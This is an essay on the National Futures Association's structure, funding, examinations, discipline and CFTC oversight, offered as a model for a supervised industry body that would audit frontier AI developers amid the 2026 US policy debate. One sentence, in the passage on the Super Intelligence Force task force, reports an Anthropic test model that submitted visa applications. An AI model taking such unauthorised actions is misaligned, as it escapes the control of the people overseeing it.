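# The National Futures Association as a model for an industry body that audits frontier AI developers

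## What the National Futures Association is and why AI policy has turned to bodies like it

The National Futures Association (NFA) is a private organization that polices the US derivatives business. It registers the firms that broker or advise on futures trading, writes rules for them, examines them and punishes those that break the rules. The industry pays for this work. A federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees the NFA and can review its penalties and cancel its rules. In *Testimony of Thomas W. Sexton* (2025), the NFA's president told a House committee that it had about 2,850 member firms and 38,000 individual members. Given his position, the testimony is a friendly account, more useful for dates and numbers than for judging how well the NFA works.

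In 2026 some AI executives and US officials began to argue for a similar body to oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They usually cited the NFA's counterpart in securities, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### Futures, brokers and the people who check on them

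A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. In spring, a farmer can sell wheat that hasn't been harvested yet to a miller or a speculator, and no longer has to worry about the price changing. Futures are one kind of derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Because the contract may run for months, both sides put up money, known as margin, in case one of them defaults. Tarbert (2021), in *Self-Regulation in the Derivatives Markets*, compares the first payment to a security deposit. A trader must pay more if their position loses value.

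Ordinary customers trade through a broker, which the law calls a futures commission merchant. The broker takes their orders and holds their money, which it must keep separate from its own in customer segregated funds. A broker that uses those funds to cover its own losses can ruin customers who never made a bad trade. Customers have little chance of spotting this because a dishonest broker's statements look much like an honest broker's, so someone else has to check.

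In this industry, self-regulatory organizations (SROs) do much of the checking. These are private bodies that write and enforce binding rules for their own industry. Tarbert, who chaired the CFTC, gives the standard case for them: they save taxpayers money, know the trade, and can change a rule or bring a case faster than a government department. Tarbert's article also raises the standard worry, that an SRO will go easy on its own members. US financial law addresses this by adding a supervising agency, a government body that reviews the SRO's rules, hears appeals from its decisions and steps in when it is too lenient. An SRO under this kind of control is a supervised industry body, and most of the AI proposals that invoke FINRA are for a body of this kind.

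### From the Chicago exchanges to a national body

Futures exchanges policed their own members long before the federal government regulated them. The Chicago Board of Trade opened in 1848, and on February 18, 1859, the governor of Illinois signed a law that gave the exchange authority over its members. In 1868 it banned corners, in which a trader buys so much of a commodity and its futures that the price has to rise. Tarbert calls this the first regulatory effort anywhere to prevent market manipulation. The exchanges had a selfish reason to police their members because, as Representative Poage told the House in 1973, unscrupulous trading drove away the public whose confidence they depended on.

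Congress passed its first law on futures markets in 1922, and by the early 1970s a small office inside the Department of Agriculture oversaw the exchanges. Members of Congress had come to think this oversight was too weak. "It is difficult to act both as the law enforcer and the accused," Senator Philip Hart said in the 1973 debate. Using margin as his example, Hart argued that an exchange understands it better than any federal agency would but might still set it too low, in which case someone outside the exchange needs the power to change it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act of October 1974 followed that general plan. It left the first decision to the exchanges and created a new agency, the CFTC, to oversee them. The CFTC opened in April 1975.

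A second problem was that, as the futures business grew in the 1970s, more and more of the firms dealing with the public belonged to no exchange. Some were brokers, while others advised on trades or ran commodity pools, which are funds that trade futures with many investors' money. No exchange's rules applied to these firms, and Tarbert, quoting a former NFA president, describes "a widening gap in the regulatory structure".

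The same 1974 Act offered a remedy by creating a legal status, the registered futures association, for a private body that would directly police its members under CFTC oversight. Congress left it to the industry to set up such a body, and industry leaders spent several years working out a design with the agency, members of Congress, the firms and the exchanges. The CFTC registered the NFA in September 1981. The NFA began work on October 1, 1982, eight years after the Act, which is a long time by the standards of the AI debate.

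The NFA is still the only registered futures association. Sexton also stresses that it operates no market and is not a trade association. Exchanges, by contrast, police traders whose business they also want. The NFA does monitor trading for two futures exchanges and eleven swaps platforms, but as a contractor. Because it is not a trade association, it also differs from the groups that lobby for the industry in Washington. FINRA is more similar, with the plain difference that it covers securities under the SEC, while the NFA covers futures and swaps under the CFTC. The two features Sexton stresses remove two of the more obvious conflicts of interest, but they do not settle whether the NFA is independent of the firms that fund it.

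The NFA now oversees far more than its founders envisioned. In the early 2000s federal appeals courts held that certain currency trades sold to the public fell outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. The dealers selling them were NFA members, so the NFA wrote rules for them, with the CFTC's approval, and regulated them under those rules until Congress clarified the agency's powers in 2008. In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC authority over swaps, privately negotiated derivatives that large banks trade with one another and with their clients. In early 2013 the CFTC required swap dealers to join the NFA, which by Sexton's account had "little, if any" experience with swaps before that. The NFA now has more than 100 swap dealers as members, and since 2016 it has also reviewed the mathematical models that some of them use to calculate how much collateral a trade needs.

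### The AI debate of 2026

Policymakers began turning to such bodies when the US government was improvising its oversight of new AI models. The cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and business leaders. President Trump had signed an order for a light, voluntary review of new models, but in June the administration went further. It used export controls to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal carried in July.

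In mid-July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing an AI standards body, similar to FINRA, that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who endorsed or praised the idea. It also lists David Sacks, a Trump adviser who has generally opposed anything like a licensing regime for AI but preferred this proposal to direct government regulation. Critics objected within days, pointing to FINRA's record and to Hassabis's suggestion that participation be voluntary at first.

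The administration was already working on something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, and by the time of the Bloomberg story the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Open questions included who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would run and exactly what the SEC would do. The SEC has no particular expertise in AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies.

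Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, was struggling. In July it lost its director, who had served for about three months. Kahn reports that some believed the office had lost influence in a contest between agencies over who should lead on AI. A private body funded by industry may have looked like a quicker route to oversight.

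For a few weeks, an SRO for AI developers seemed likely. On July 23, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a "FINRA-style regulator". Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for the companies that build state-of-the-art models. In August, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that the draft had stalled for the moment.

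Congress was slowly pursuing its own legislation. Also on July 23, Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues of both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

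The White House eventually produced something softer than an SRO. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves, and notes that the text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

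In October Trump named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton used to chair the SEC, as Combs (2026) notes in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, and the SEC supervises FINRA. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The task force did tell the companies that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents. It already had one such case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

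Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January, which changes who will write any statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were under consideration by early December: a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would make an industry body the regulator, although MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent private organizations to do the testing. The task force gave the six signers of the accord until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

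Interest in a supervised industry body peaked in July, and no order or law had created one by early December. The idea could still be revived, because the accord leaves each developer to hire its own auditor, with no common body that could fine or expel anyone, and the bills have yet to pass. If the auditors disappoint and Congress stalls, a supervised industry body is the obvious next option, and officials have already drafted an order for one.

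### Why look at futures when everyone cites securities

Nearly all the proposals for such a body cite FINRA, as do their opponents, but the NFA hardly comes up. Critics also draw on the wider history of finance. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues that this history supports a narrow role at most for self-regulatory organizations. But FINRA alone is weak evidence for a general claim about what industry bodies can do. The NFA is a second case, having overseen the futures industry for more than forty years.

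That second version also corrects Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only federal agency with express statutory power to delegate authority to SROs and supervise them. The CFTC has had that kind of authority over registered futures associations since 1974. Congress can therefore create a new legal status for a new industry and choose a suitable supervisor, without putting AI safety under a securities regulator.

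The NFA also resembles a future AI body in that it had to learn about swaps, a field it did not know, while already responsible for overseeing them. Some of what it now examines is its members' own models, though these are models of financial risk. The analogy is limited, since the NFA has thousands of members where an AI body might have six, and missing money is easier to define than an unsafe model. Still, the NFA's record is long enough to offer some evidence on whether a body funded and governed by AI developers could credibly audit and discipline them, a question that the debate of 2026 has mostly argued from principle.

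## How the NFA admits, examines and disciplines its members

US federal law requires most kinds of futures business to register with the CFTC, and the CFTC makes nearly all of those registrants join the NFA. Sexton told Congress that membership is compulsory because, if it were voluntary, the firms least likely to follow the rules would never join, and a member that disliked a rule or faced punishment could resign.

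### Compulsory membership

Joining starts with registration, which the NFA handles on the CFTC's behalf. Its staff investigate the background of each firm and its professionals and decide whether they meet fitness standards. Futures commission merchants, which are brokers that hold customers' money, must register. So must introducing brokers, which find customers and take their orders but leave the money with a futures commission merchant. The other main groups are commodity pool operators, trading advisors, swap dealers and dealers who sell currency trades to the public. Individuals who work for these firms, whom the NFA calls associates, may also have to register. The law firm Dechert (2026) notes an exception to compulsory membership for advisors with no discretion over their clients' trading, who must register but don't have to join.

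The CFTC took more than thirty years to extend compulsory membership to all these groups. Its rule covered futures commission merchants in 1983, swap dealers in 2012, and pool operators, trading advisors and introducing brokers only in 2015, according to FIA (2019), the futures industry's trade association. The NFA had its own rule from the beginning, Bylaw 1101, which dates from 1981 and forbids members to do business with a non-member that should be registered with the CFTC. An older SEC notice describes the ban similarly and lists brokers and pool operators among the non-members it covers.

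Someone who raises money for a commodity pool without registering still needs a broker to place the pool's trades, and any broker that can do so is an NFA member. The broker has to find out who its customer is or risk a disciplinary case, so the NFA doesn't have to find every unregistered operator itself. The bylaw restricting whom members can deal with mattered most before 2015, when no CFTC rule required pool operators and introducing brokers to join the NFA. They joined because they needed brokers, and the brokers could not deal with them otherwise.

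CFTC regulations require a registered futures association, such as the NFA, to hold its members to business standards at least as strict as the CFTC's own. Compulsory membership would achieve little if the NFA's rules were weaker than the government's. The NFA can also set stricter standards than the CFTC, and often has.

A futures firm can leave the NFA, but it then loses its right to operate. The NFA (2018) told members that it would treat failure to pay certain fees, including fees for late financial reports, as a request to withdraw. This lets the NFA collect small debts without having to sue.

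On June 30, 2025, the NFA had 2,831 member firms, 37,057 associates and 512 employees, according to its *2025 Annual Review*. That is one employee for every five or six firms, and those employees also process registrations, run arbitrations and monitor trading for outside exchanges.

### Who sits on the board

The same review lists 22 directors. Fourteen come from member firms and exchanges: four from futures commission merchants, four from swap and currency dealers, three from pool operators and trading advisors, one from an introducing broker and two from exchanges. Their employers include Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, HSBC and the exchange operator CME Group. The other eight are public representatives. The industry directors could pass a measure even if all the public representatives opposed it.

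Sexton (2025) openly described the board as "primarily composed of representatives from NFA Member firms" in testimony to the Senate in July. In this view, the purpose of self-regulation is to use industry expertise. The industry seats also represent businesses with different interests. A pool operator is a broker's customer and may want stricter rules on brokers than the brokers do. No category of business holds more than four of the 22 seats.

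NFA members elect the board's member directors. *Executive Representative Reminder and Board and Nominating Committee Members* (2021), a notice to members, describes the procedure then in force. Members suggested names to a nominating committee, which chose candidates, and other members could add candidates by petition. Each firm named one person to cast its vote in contested elections. At least two directors had to come from the ten largest futures commission merchants and at least two from smaller ones. The nominating committee had twelve members, three from each of four groups of member firms, and no seat for a public representative.

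The board chooses the public representatives. In February 2021 it elected five to two-year terms, according to a legal notice on Mondaq. A public representative must have no material relationship with the NFA that could reasonably affect their independent judgment. FindKnowDo's *NFA Proposes Changes to Bylaws on Qualifications for Public Directors* reports that the board later approved adding "decision-making" to that test. The test excludes people with current conflicts, but it doesn't require anyone to come from outside finance or to speak for customers. The eight public representatives in the 2025 review included an emeritus law professor, an information security chief at Amazon and the chief economist of an investment adviser.

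The NFA has changed its board several times, usually by making it smaller. In 2015 it proposed cutting the board from 35 seats, letting non-members nominate public representatives, and having only the public representatives choose the executive committee's public members. Previously the whole board chose them, according to National Law Review's *National Futures Association (NFA) Proposes Amendments to Its Articles of Incorporation* (2015). Member firms had to approve these changes because they vote on amendments to the NFA's founding articles, so they can refuse to give up control even when their own directors favor it.

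The board had 29 seats by 2021, ten of them public, and 22 by 2025. Every group lost at least one seat, and the public share rose slightly, from about 34 percent to 36 percent. Both figures are close to the 35 percent target that an earlier amendment set for 2016 onward, according to FindKnowDo's *NFA Proposes Amendments to Governance Structure in Articles of Incorporation*. The executive committee had a similar balance in the 2025 review, with three public representatives among its eight members.

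Further governance changes took effect in February 2024 and introduced term limits for directors. Gerald Corcoran, the chair in 2025, welcomed the limits in the annual review. He had served on the board for nearly two decades and was also chief executive of R.J. O'Brien, a futures broker that the NFA regulates. Term limits should stop a few long-serving directors from dominating the board, but people from the industry will still replace the industry directors who leave.

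FINRA's board, by contrast, had a public majority in 2020. Its 24 members were 13 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive (FINRA, 2020). Because 13 is the smallest possible majority of 24, the public governors could outvote the rest only if they all agreed. Eight of the 15 members of FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which hears disciplinary appeals, also came from outside the industry.

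Securities firms elect only seven of FINRA's governors: three from small firms (no more than 150 registered staff), one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms (at least 500). According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board appoints the rest, including every public governor, from candidates that a nominating committee recommends. So at both the NFA and FINRA, the sitting board picks its public members, and no government official or customer group has a vote. Anyone who proposes "a FINRA for AI" with a public majority should specify who would choose the public members.

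### Dues and a fee on trades

The NFA takes no taxpayer money. Most of its income comes from membership dues and an assessment on public trading volume in exchange-listed futures. Swaps are not exchange-listed futures, so swap dealers presumably pay mostly through dues. The accounting firm Grant Thornton audits the NFA's accounts.

The trading fee gives the NFA a source of income that no single firm can easily cut off. For example, if the fee were two cents a contract and a broker's customers traded ten million contracts a year, the NFA would collect $200,000 from that business whether its examiners found the broker's books in order or found money missing. If the NFA then expelled the broker, many of the customers would move to another member, and the NFA would still collect the fee on their trades.

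An auditor that a company hires for each audit is in a weaker position than the NFA, because it knows the company can choose someone more agreeable next year. The AI developers that signed the White House accord have this leverage over the safety auditors they hire. A levy on the whole industry, paid to one body that no developer could replace, would remove that leverage.

The levy protects the examiner from the firm under examination better than it protects the NFA from its members as a group. The NFA earns more when the public trades more, which gives it some reason to dislike a rule that would shrink the whole market. It also spends the industry's money under a board with an industry majority. If most members thought examinations had become too demanding, their directors could hold down the budget without interfering in a single case.

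### How a rule gets made

Sexton describes NFA rule-making as finding the industry's best practices and then requiring everyone to follow them. When staff see a problem, they work on a draft rule with the CFTC, trade associations and committees of members. If the board approves the draft, the NFA sends it to the CFTC, which can review it. Before a rule takes effect, the NFA explains it to members through notices, workshops and webinars. It sent 27 notices in the year to June 2025.

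The NFA can change its rules quickly. On May 21, 2026, the board unanimously approved changes to the questionnaire that members fill in about their business and to the supervision of branch offices. Katten's *NFA Seeks to Ease Member Requirements Regarding Annual Questionnaire Filings* (2026) explains that the NFA submitted both under a provision that lets a rule take effect ten days after the CFTC receives it, unless the agency decides to review it formally. The questionnaire change took effect on June 15, less than four weeks after the board's vote. Some people who were both principals and registered associates of a firm no longer had to submit the form themselves. From July 1, a branch manager could supervise more than one office and do so remotely.

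The NFA revised the questionnaire rules about twenty months after tightening them in October 2024. A federal agency would usually need longer. But both of the 2026 changes made things easier for members, and a unanimous vote to reduce paperwork is little evidence of how the board handles a rule its members would strongly oppose.

The NFA's response to the boiler rooms of the 1990s is a better example of its strictness. These firms, in South Florida and California, used high-pressure calls to sell options to the public. When the NFA or the CFTC closed one, a related firm would open under a new name with many of the same brokers. The NFA responded by requiring firms that hired people from a business closed for sales fraud to hold more capital, record their sales calls and get its approval before using promotional material. It also restricted radio and television advertising and banned sales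 pitches that exaggerated the chance of large profits.

Sexton credits these rules, and enforcement by both bodies, with ending large-scale boiler rooms. The rules were tough, but they probably placed little burden on the established firms on the board. Most large brokers did not want to hire those salespeople, and the boiler rooms damaged the whole industry's reputation. An industry board finds it much easier to be strict with a disreputable fringe than with its biggest members.

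Because NFA rules bind the member, they can also cover business outside the derivatives market. The NFA's older rules mainly covered derivatives and retail currency trading. In 2018 it began requiring members that dealt in digital assets to give customers extra warnings. It later adopted Compliance Rule 2-51, which applies standards on fraud, fair dealing and supervision to members' direct trading in commodities such as Bitcoin and Ether. A company that did not have to join the NFA, and never did, could sell Bitcoin without following these rules.

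Government staff sometimes shape an NFA rule before the NFA formally submits it. The NFA also oversees some trading in security futures, which are futures on securities such as individual stocks, and for that work it had to satisfy the SEC. When they discussed the NFA's rules, SEC staff suggested that it follow the options rules of the NASD, FINRA's predecessor. They told it to look at the rules for people who write options, because writing an option carries risks closer to those of a futures trade than buying an option does. The NFA used that advice in drafting its proposal.

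### How examiners choose firms and what they check

The NFA's largest departments monitor members and investigate possible violations. They decide which firms to examine according to risk, so the interval between visits varies by firm. Sexton's testimony does not give a typical interval. Between visits, staff study the financial and operating data that firms send in, along with customer complaints, currency trades and disputes over the value of swaps. They learn what each firm does from the member questionnaire. The NFA's information center, where callers can file complaints, took about 16,000 calls in the year to June 2025.

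Choosing which firms to examine based on risk lets a small staff spend its time where trouble seems likely. But much of the information used to judge risk comes from the firms themselves, so a firm that lies well can look safe, as Peregrine Financial Group did for years while its owner forged bank statements.

Examiners look for different things in different businesses. At a futures commission merchant, they check above all that the customers' money is there. At a pool operator, they trace what happened to the fund's assets, because past cases have involved improper loans and advances from pools. At sales firms, they look at what brokers tell customers. Other cases have concerned abuses on electronic trading platforms and weak controls against money laundering.

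Since early 2013, the NFA and CME have checked customer balances every day directly with the banks and other institutions that hold the money, rather than relying on the broker's word or paperwork. Each broker, formally a futures commission merchant, also reports daily how much it owes its customers, and the two regulators can compare the figures. If a broker owes customers $500 million and the banks confirm only $480 million, the gap should show up within a day. The check works because a third party holds the money and can confirm the amount.

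Swap dealers needed a different approach, which the NFA worked out with the CFTC and the dealers. At first, staff read each dealer's written policies to see whether they covered the main CFTC rules. Later, staff began examinations that tested whether dealers complied. The NFA already reviewed some dealers' collateral models, and in 2021 it also began reviewing the models that some dealers use to measure market and credit risk when they calculate how much capital they need.

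Some brokers belong to both the NFA and an exchange. To avoid examining them twice, the NFA and the exchanges divide the work, and one body leads the audits of each shared member. In 2004, the NFA was not the lead auditor for 21 exchange-member brokers that had also registered to deal in security futures (Federal Register, 2004). The law still made it responsible for checking those firms' security futures business, so it had a bylaw that allowed an agreement to reduce the number of separate audits. NFA membership therefore does not guarantee that the NFA's own staff audit a firm's main business.

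### From finding to penalty

An older CFTC staff review describes how the NFA handles a disciplinary case. The compliance department finds a possible violation, and an investigation follows in which enforcement lawyers may take part. The results go to the Business Conduct Committee, which decides whether to bring charges. Staff can also investigate when they think a violation is about to happen, according to CertFuel's *NFA Disciplinary Procedures*, a study guide for people taking the industry's licensing exams.

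In a hypothetical case, examiners visit a pool operator and find that it has lent $2 million of the fund's money to a company that the operator's owner controls. The compliance staff gather the loan papers and bank records and send a report to the Business Conduct Committee. If the committee thinks the matter is minor, it can close the case, perhaps with a warning letter, which does not count as a penalty. A loan like this would more likely lead to a complaint, the formal document that sets out the charges.

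The firm then answers the complaint. It can offer to settle, or it can deny the charges and go to a hearing, where a separate panel decides the case. If the panel expels the firm, the firm has 15 days to file a notice of appeal to the NFA's Appeals Committee. After that, it can ask the CFTC to review the Committee's decision. Under the rules in the eCFR, the CFTC will normally refuse to hear a firm that knowingly skipped the internal appeal, so the NFA gets a chance to correct its own mistakes first.

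A settlement takes much less time than a contested case. On September 3, 2025, the Business Conduct Committee issued a complaint against Oil Brokerage Limited, an introducing broker based in London. The firm offered to settle, and the NFA filed the decision on November 12, ten weeks after the complaint. NFA's *In the Matter of Oil Brokerage Limited* (2025) records that the committee that had charged the firm also accepted its offer and issued the decision. In a contested case, a hearing panel would have decided the outcome. The committee's double role makes settlements fast, but it also makes the penalty depend heavily on the committee's own judgment of what is fair.

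The case number, 25-BCC-009, suggests that the committee had issued only about nine complaints by early September, though the NFA had more than 2,800 member firms. Most dealings between examiners and members apparently end without a formal charge.

Penalties range from fines to suspension and expulsion, and a panel can order a firm to fix a problem. According to CertFuel, the maximum fine is $500,000 per violation. That could ruin a small introducing broker but would have little effect on a bank with a swap dealing business, for which suspension or expulsion is the more serious threat because it can't continue that business as a non-member. Disciplinary actions appear in BASIC, a free public database where customers can look up a firm's history before sending it money.

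Disciplinary fines do not by themselves repay customers, but the NFA also returned about $640,000 in restitution to more than 260 people in the year to June 2025, an average of less than $2,500 each. Customers with a dispute over futures or currency trades can also take a member to NFA arbitration, which Sexton describes as generally cheaper and faster than court. The CFTC's rules for reviewing disciplinary cases do not cover arbitration decisions or suspensions solely for unpaid dues.

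A full case is too slow when a firm may be emptying customers' accounts. In such emergencies the NFA can take a member responsibility action, under which it restricts the firm first and hears its side afterwards. This is a severe power for a private body, since a few weeks without business can ruin a broker that later proves to have done nothing wrong. Without it, though, customers' money could be gone before the hearing.

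The NFA has used its emergency powers most against the currency dealers of the early 2000s. At one point there were more than forty of these firms, less than 1 percent of the membership. They took in customers' money, ran the trading platform and took the other side of customers' trades. Sexton told Congress that they accounted for a fifth of the NFA's arbitration cases and more than half of its emergency actions.

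## What the CFTC has delegated and what it can overrule

The NFA's legal authority comes from section 17 of the Commodity Exchange Act (7 U.S.C. § 21), which Congress added in 1974. The section applies to any futures association that qualifies, and most of its text either sets conditions on the private association or gives the CFTC power over it.

### Membership rules and government powers

Some of the NFA's power over a firm comes from membership, which binds the firm to the NFA's rules. Congress has dictated some of the content of these rules. Since 1983 a futures association has had to set training standards, sales standards and financial requirements, including rules on segregating customers' money. It must also audit members for compliance with the financial requirements. In 1992 Congress added guidelines for firms that find new customers by telephone, which can include a three-day wait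 before an inexperienced customer's first order.

The rest is government power that the CFTC has delegated, above all registration. Section 17 allows the CFTC to give an association any part of the registration work for its members. The NFA can refuse, restrict, suspend or revoke a registration, and its order legally counts as the CFTC's own unless the CFTC agrees to review it. If the CFTC declines, the person affected can appeal directly to a federal court of appeals. If the CFTC reviews the order, it must accept the NFA's findings of fact as long as the weight of the evidence supports them.

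A firm goes out of business if it loses its registration, which is a federal license, or if it is expelled from the NFA, a private body that the CFTC requires most registrants to join. A law creating an AI body would have to specify whether that body licenses developers for the government or only disciplines companies that a separate law requires to join. Licensing would give the body more power, but it would also raise a more serious constitutional question about how closely an agency must control a private body acting in its place.

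### How the delegations grew

According to Sexton, the CFTC handed registration to the NFA more than forty years ago and has also delegated several other tasks it used to do itself. The NFA now reviews the disclosure documents that pool operators and trading advisors give to clients, the financial statements of commodity pools and introducing brokers, the notices that pool operators file to claim exemptions, and disputes over what a swap is worth.

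The largest addition to the NFA's duties was overseeing swap dealers, which came to include approving some dealers' risk models. Tarbert quotes a CFTC general counsel who said in 2016 that the NFA also receives trading data directly from swap data repositories, the central databases of swap trades.

The CFTC leaves most examinations to other organizations. By Tarbert's figures, the NFA carried out 4,340 examinations between 2015 and 2020, counting a firm once for each capacity in which it had registered. The exchange group CME carried out 305. CFTC staff carried out 21, all at clearinghouses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. So the CFTC must learn much of what it knows about brokers, pools and swap dealers from the NFA, which it supervises.

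The CFTC could in principle take the work back. Section 17 allows it to charge extra fees to registrants outside any association and to write extra rules for them. The CFTC instead extended compulsory membership to these registrants, noting in its proposal that it would otherwise have to do the association's job for them itself.

### Conditions on the association

Before the CFTC can register an association, it must find that the association serves the public interest and can carry out its duties. The association's rules must give members fair representation and divide dues equitably. They must also guarantee that an accused member receives specific charges, a chance to answer them and a written decision with reasons.

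Since 1992 the law has also required that at least 20 percent of the board's regular voting members be qualified people who don't belong to the association or whom it doesn't regulate. On the NFA's board of 22, that means at least five seats; public representatives held eight in 2025. Congress set the minimum low enough that the industry keeps control of any association that does no more than meet it.

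CFTC regulations also bar any single group or class of members from dominating a governing board or disciplinary panel (eCFR, *Registered Futures Associations*). Congress similarly requires major disciplinary committees to include people from parts of the industry other than the accused firm's, so a panel judging a broker can't consist only of brokers. These rules protect pool operators from brokers, and small firms from large ones, but they do little for the public when all the members want the same thing. They would do even less in an AI body whose few members were all in the same business.

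The regulations also guard against established firms using the association against newcomers. An association can't set dues that keep people out of the business, and it must show that it will promote open competition among its members. If its rules later fall short of the CFTC's requirements, the agency can, after a hearing, suspend its registration until the association fixes them.

### From a board vote to a binding rule

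The NFA must send the CFTC every change to its rules. Under the ten-day provision, a change can take effect without approval unless the agency announces a review or the NFA asks for one. The NFA used this provision to change its member questionnaire in 2026, and the change became binding on members less than four weeks after the board's vote.

A contested rule can take much longer. Suppose the CFTC had received the questionnaire change on June 1 and announced a review by June 11. It would have had until November 28, 180 days after receipt, to approve the change or start proceedings to reject it, and until June 1, 2027 to finish any proceedings it started. If it missed either deadline, the NFA could have put the change into effect without approval, though the CFTC could still have rejected it later. The NFA can agree to extend both deadlines, and it has some reason to agree if the CFTC asks,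 because the CFTC supervises it.

The CFTC therefore has to act to stop a rule, so delay favors the NFA. Its grounds for stopping one are also limited. It must approve a rule that is consistent with section 17 and doesn't violate any other part of the Act or the CFTC's regulations, so it can't reject a lawful rule just because its staff would have written a better one.

After a rule takes effect, the CFTC can abrogate (cancel) it by order. The agency must first give notice and a chance for a hearing, and then conclude that canceling the rule is necessary or appropriate for fair dealing, for the fair representation of members, or for the purposes of section 17. The last ground is broad and gives the CFTC considerable room to remove a rule it now considers harmful.

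Making the NFA adopt a rule is harder. Sexton told Congress that the CFTC can "require NFA to change or supplement its rules", which is true but broader than the statute. The CFTC has to make a written request first and wait a reasonable time. If the NFA doesn't comply, the CFTC can hold a hearing and impose the change by order, but only on these subjects:

- membership, qualifications and discipline
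- the way the association adopts its rules
- the way it chooses its officers and directors

A new rule on how brokers invest customers' money is not on the list. This usually doesn't matter, because the CFTC can issue its own regulation and the NFA's requirements must be at least as strict. It does matter when the CFTC has no authority over the subject, as with the currency dealers of the early 2000s. The CFTC approved the rules that the NFA wrote for those dealers, but if the NFA had refused to write them, the CFTC could hardly have used this provision to require them. An AI supervisor with no power to write safety rules would likewise depend on the industry body's willingness to act.

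The last item on the list is the most relevant to concerns about capture, because it arguably allows the CFTC to change how the NFA picks its directors even if the current directors object.

### How the CFTC reviews a penalty

When the NFA reaches a final decision in a disciplinary case, it must notify both the firm and the CFTC. Under the eCFR's *Rules Relating to Review of National Futures Association Decisions*, the decision takes effect 30 days after the notice. The firm can appeal within those 30 days for a $100 fee, but it has only ten days to ask the CFTC to put the penalty on hold. It must persuade the CFTC that a delay is justified, and the request is denied if the CFTC hasn't granted it by the time the penalty takes effect.

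Until 1986 an appeal normally suspended the penalty automatically. Congress reversed this, so an expelled firm now normally has to stop doing business while it appeals. If it appeals on the last day allowed, the NFA has 30 days to file the record, the firm has 30 more to file its brief, and the NFA has another 30 to reply. The firm may have been out of business for three months before the CFTC has all the arguments. But under the old rule, a dishonest firm could keep taking customers' money for as long as its appeal lasted.

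The CFTC can more quickly review emergency restrictions, which the NFA can impose before any hearing. The firm has ten days to ask the CFTC to suspend the restriction. If the restriction is already in force, the CFTC may decide without waiting for the NFA's response.

In an ordinary disciplinary appeal, the CFTC must uphold the NFA unless it finds at least one of six faults:

- The proceedings were fundamentally unfair.
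- The NFA broke its own procedures.
- The weight of the evidence doesn't support its findings.
- It read its rules unreasonably.
- It applied them in a way that conflicts with the purposes of the Act.
- The penalty is excessive or oppressive.

If the commissioners split evenly, the NFA's decision stands. A firm that loses can then petition a federal court of appeals. The NFA can apparently do the same when the CFTC overrules it, because in 1992 Congress deleted the words that had denied futures associations this right.

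Nearly all of this protects members from an NFA that is too harsh. The U.S. Code allows the CFTC to cancel or reduce a penalty on review, but not to increase one. CFTC staff can ask the commissioners to review a decision before it takes effect. The request suspends the decision for at least 20 days, and the commissioners can send the case back. That might lead to a heavier penalty, but the NFA would have to impose it. If the NFA decides not to bring a case, there is no final decision to review. The main fear about an industry body for AI is that it would be too lenient with its members, and an appeals process copied from section 17 would do little to prevent that.

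### What the CFTC can do about a lenient NFA

The CFTC's most direct response to NFA leniency is to act against the member itself. After a hearing, it can expel a firm from the NFA or suspend it for up to twelve months for violating the Act or the CFTC's regulations, but not for breaking a rule that only the NFA has written. The CFTC also brings its own enforcement cases under the Act. Tarbert describes the agency as primarily responsible for punishing violations of federal derivatives law, and adds that many of its significant cases start with referrals from SROs. According to Sexton, the CFTC and the NFA try not to bring duplicate cases unless they think it necessary.

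The CFTC can therefore prosecute without the NFA's permission. But it relies on the NFA's examiners to find wrongdoing, which is a weakness because the NFA won't refer a fraud if its examiners miss it or prefer not to look.

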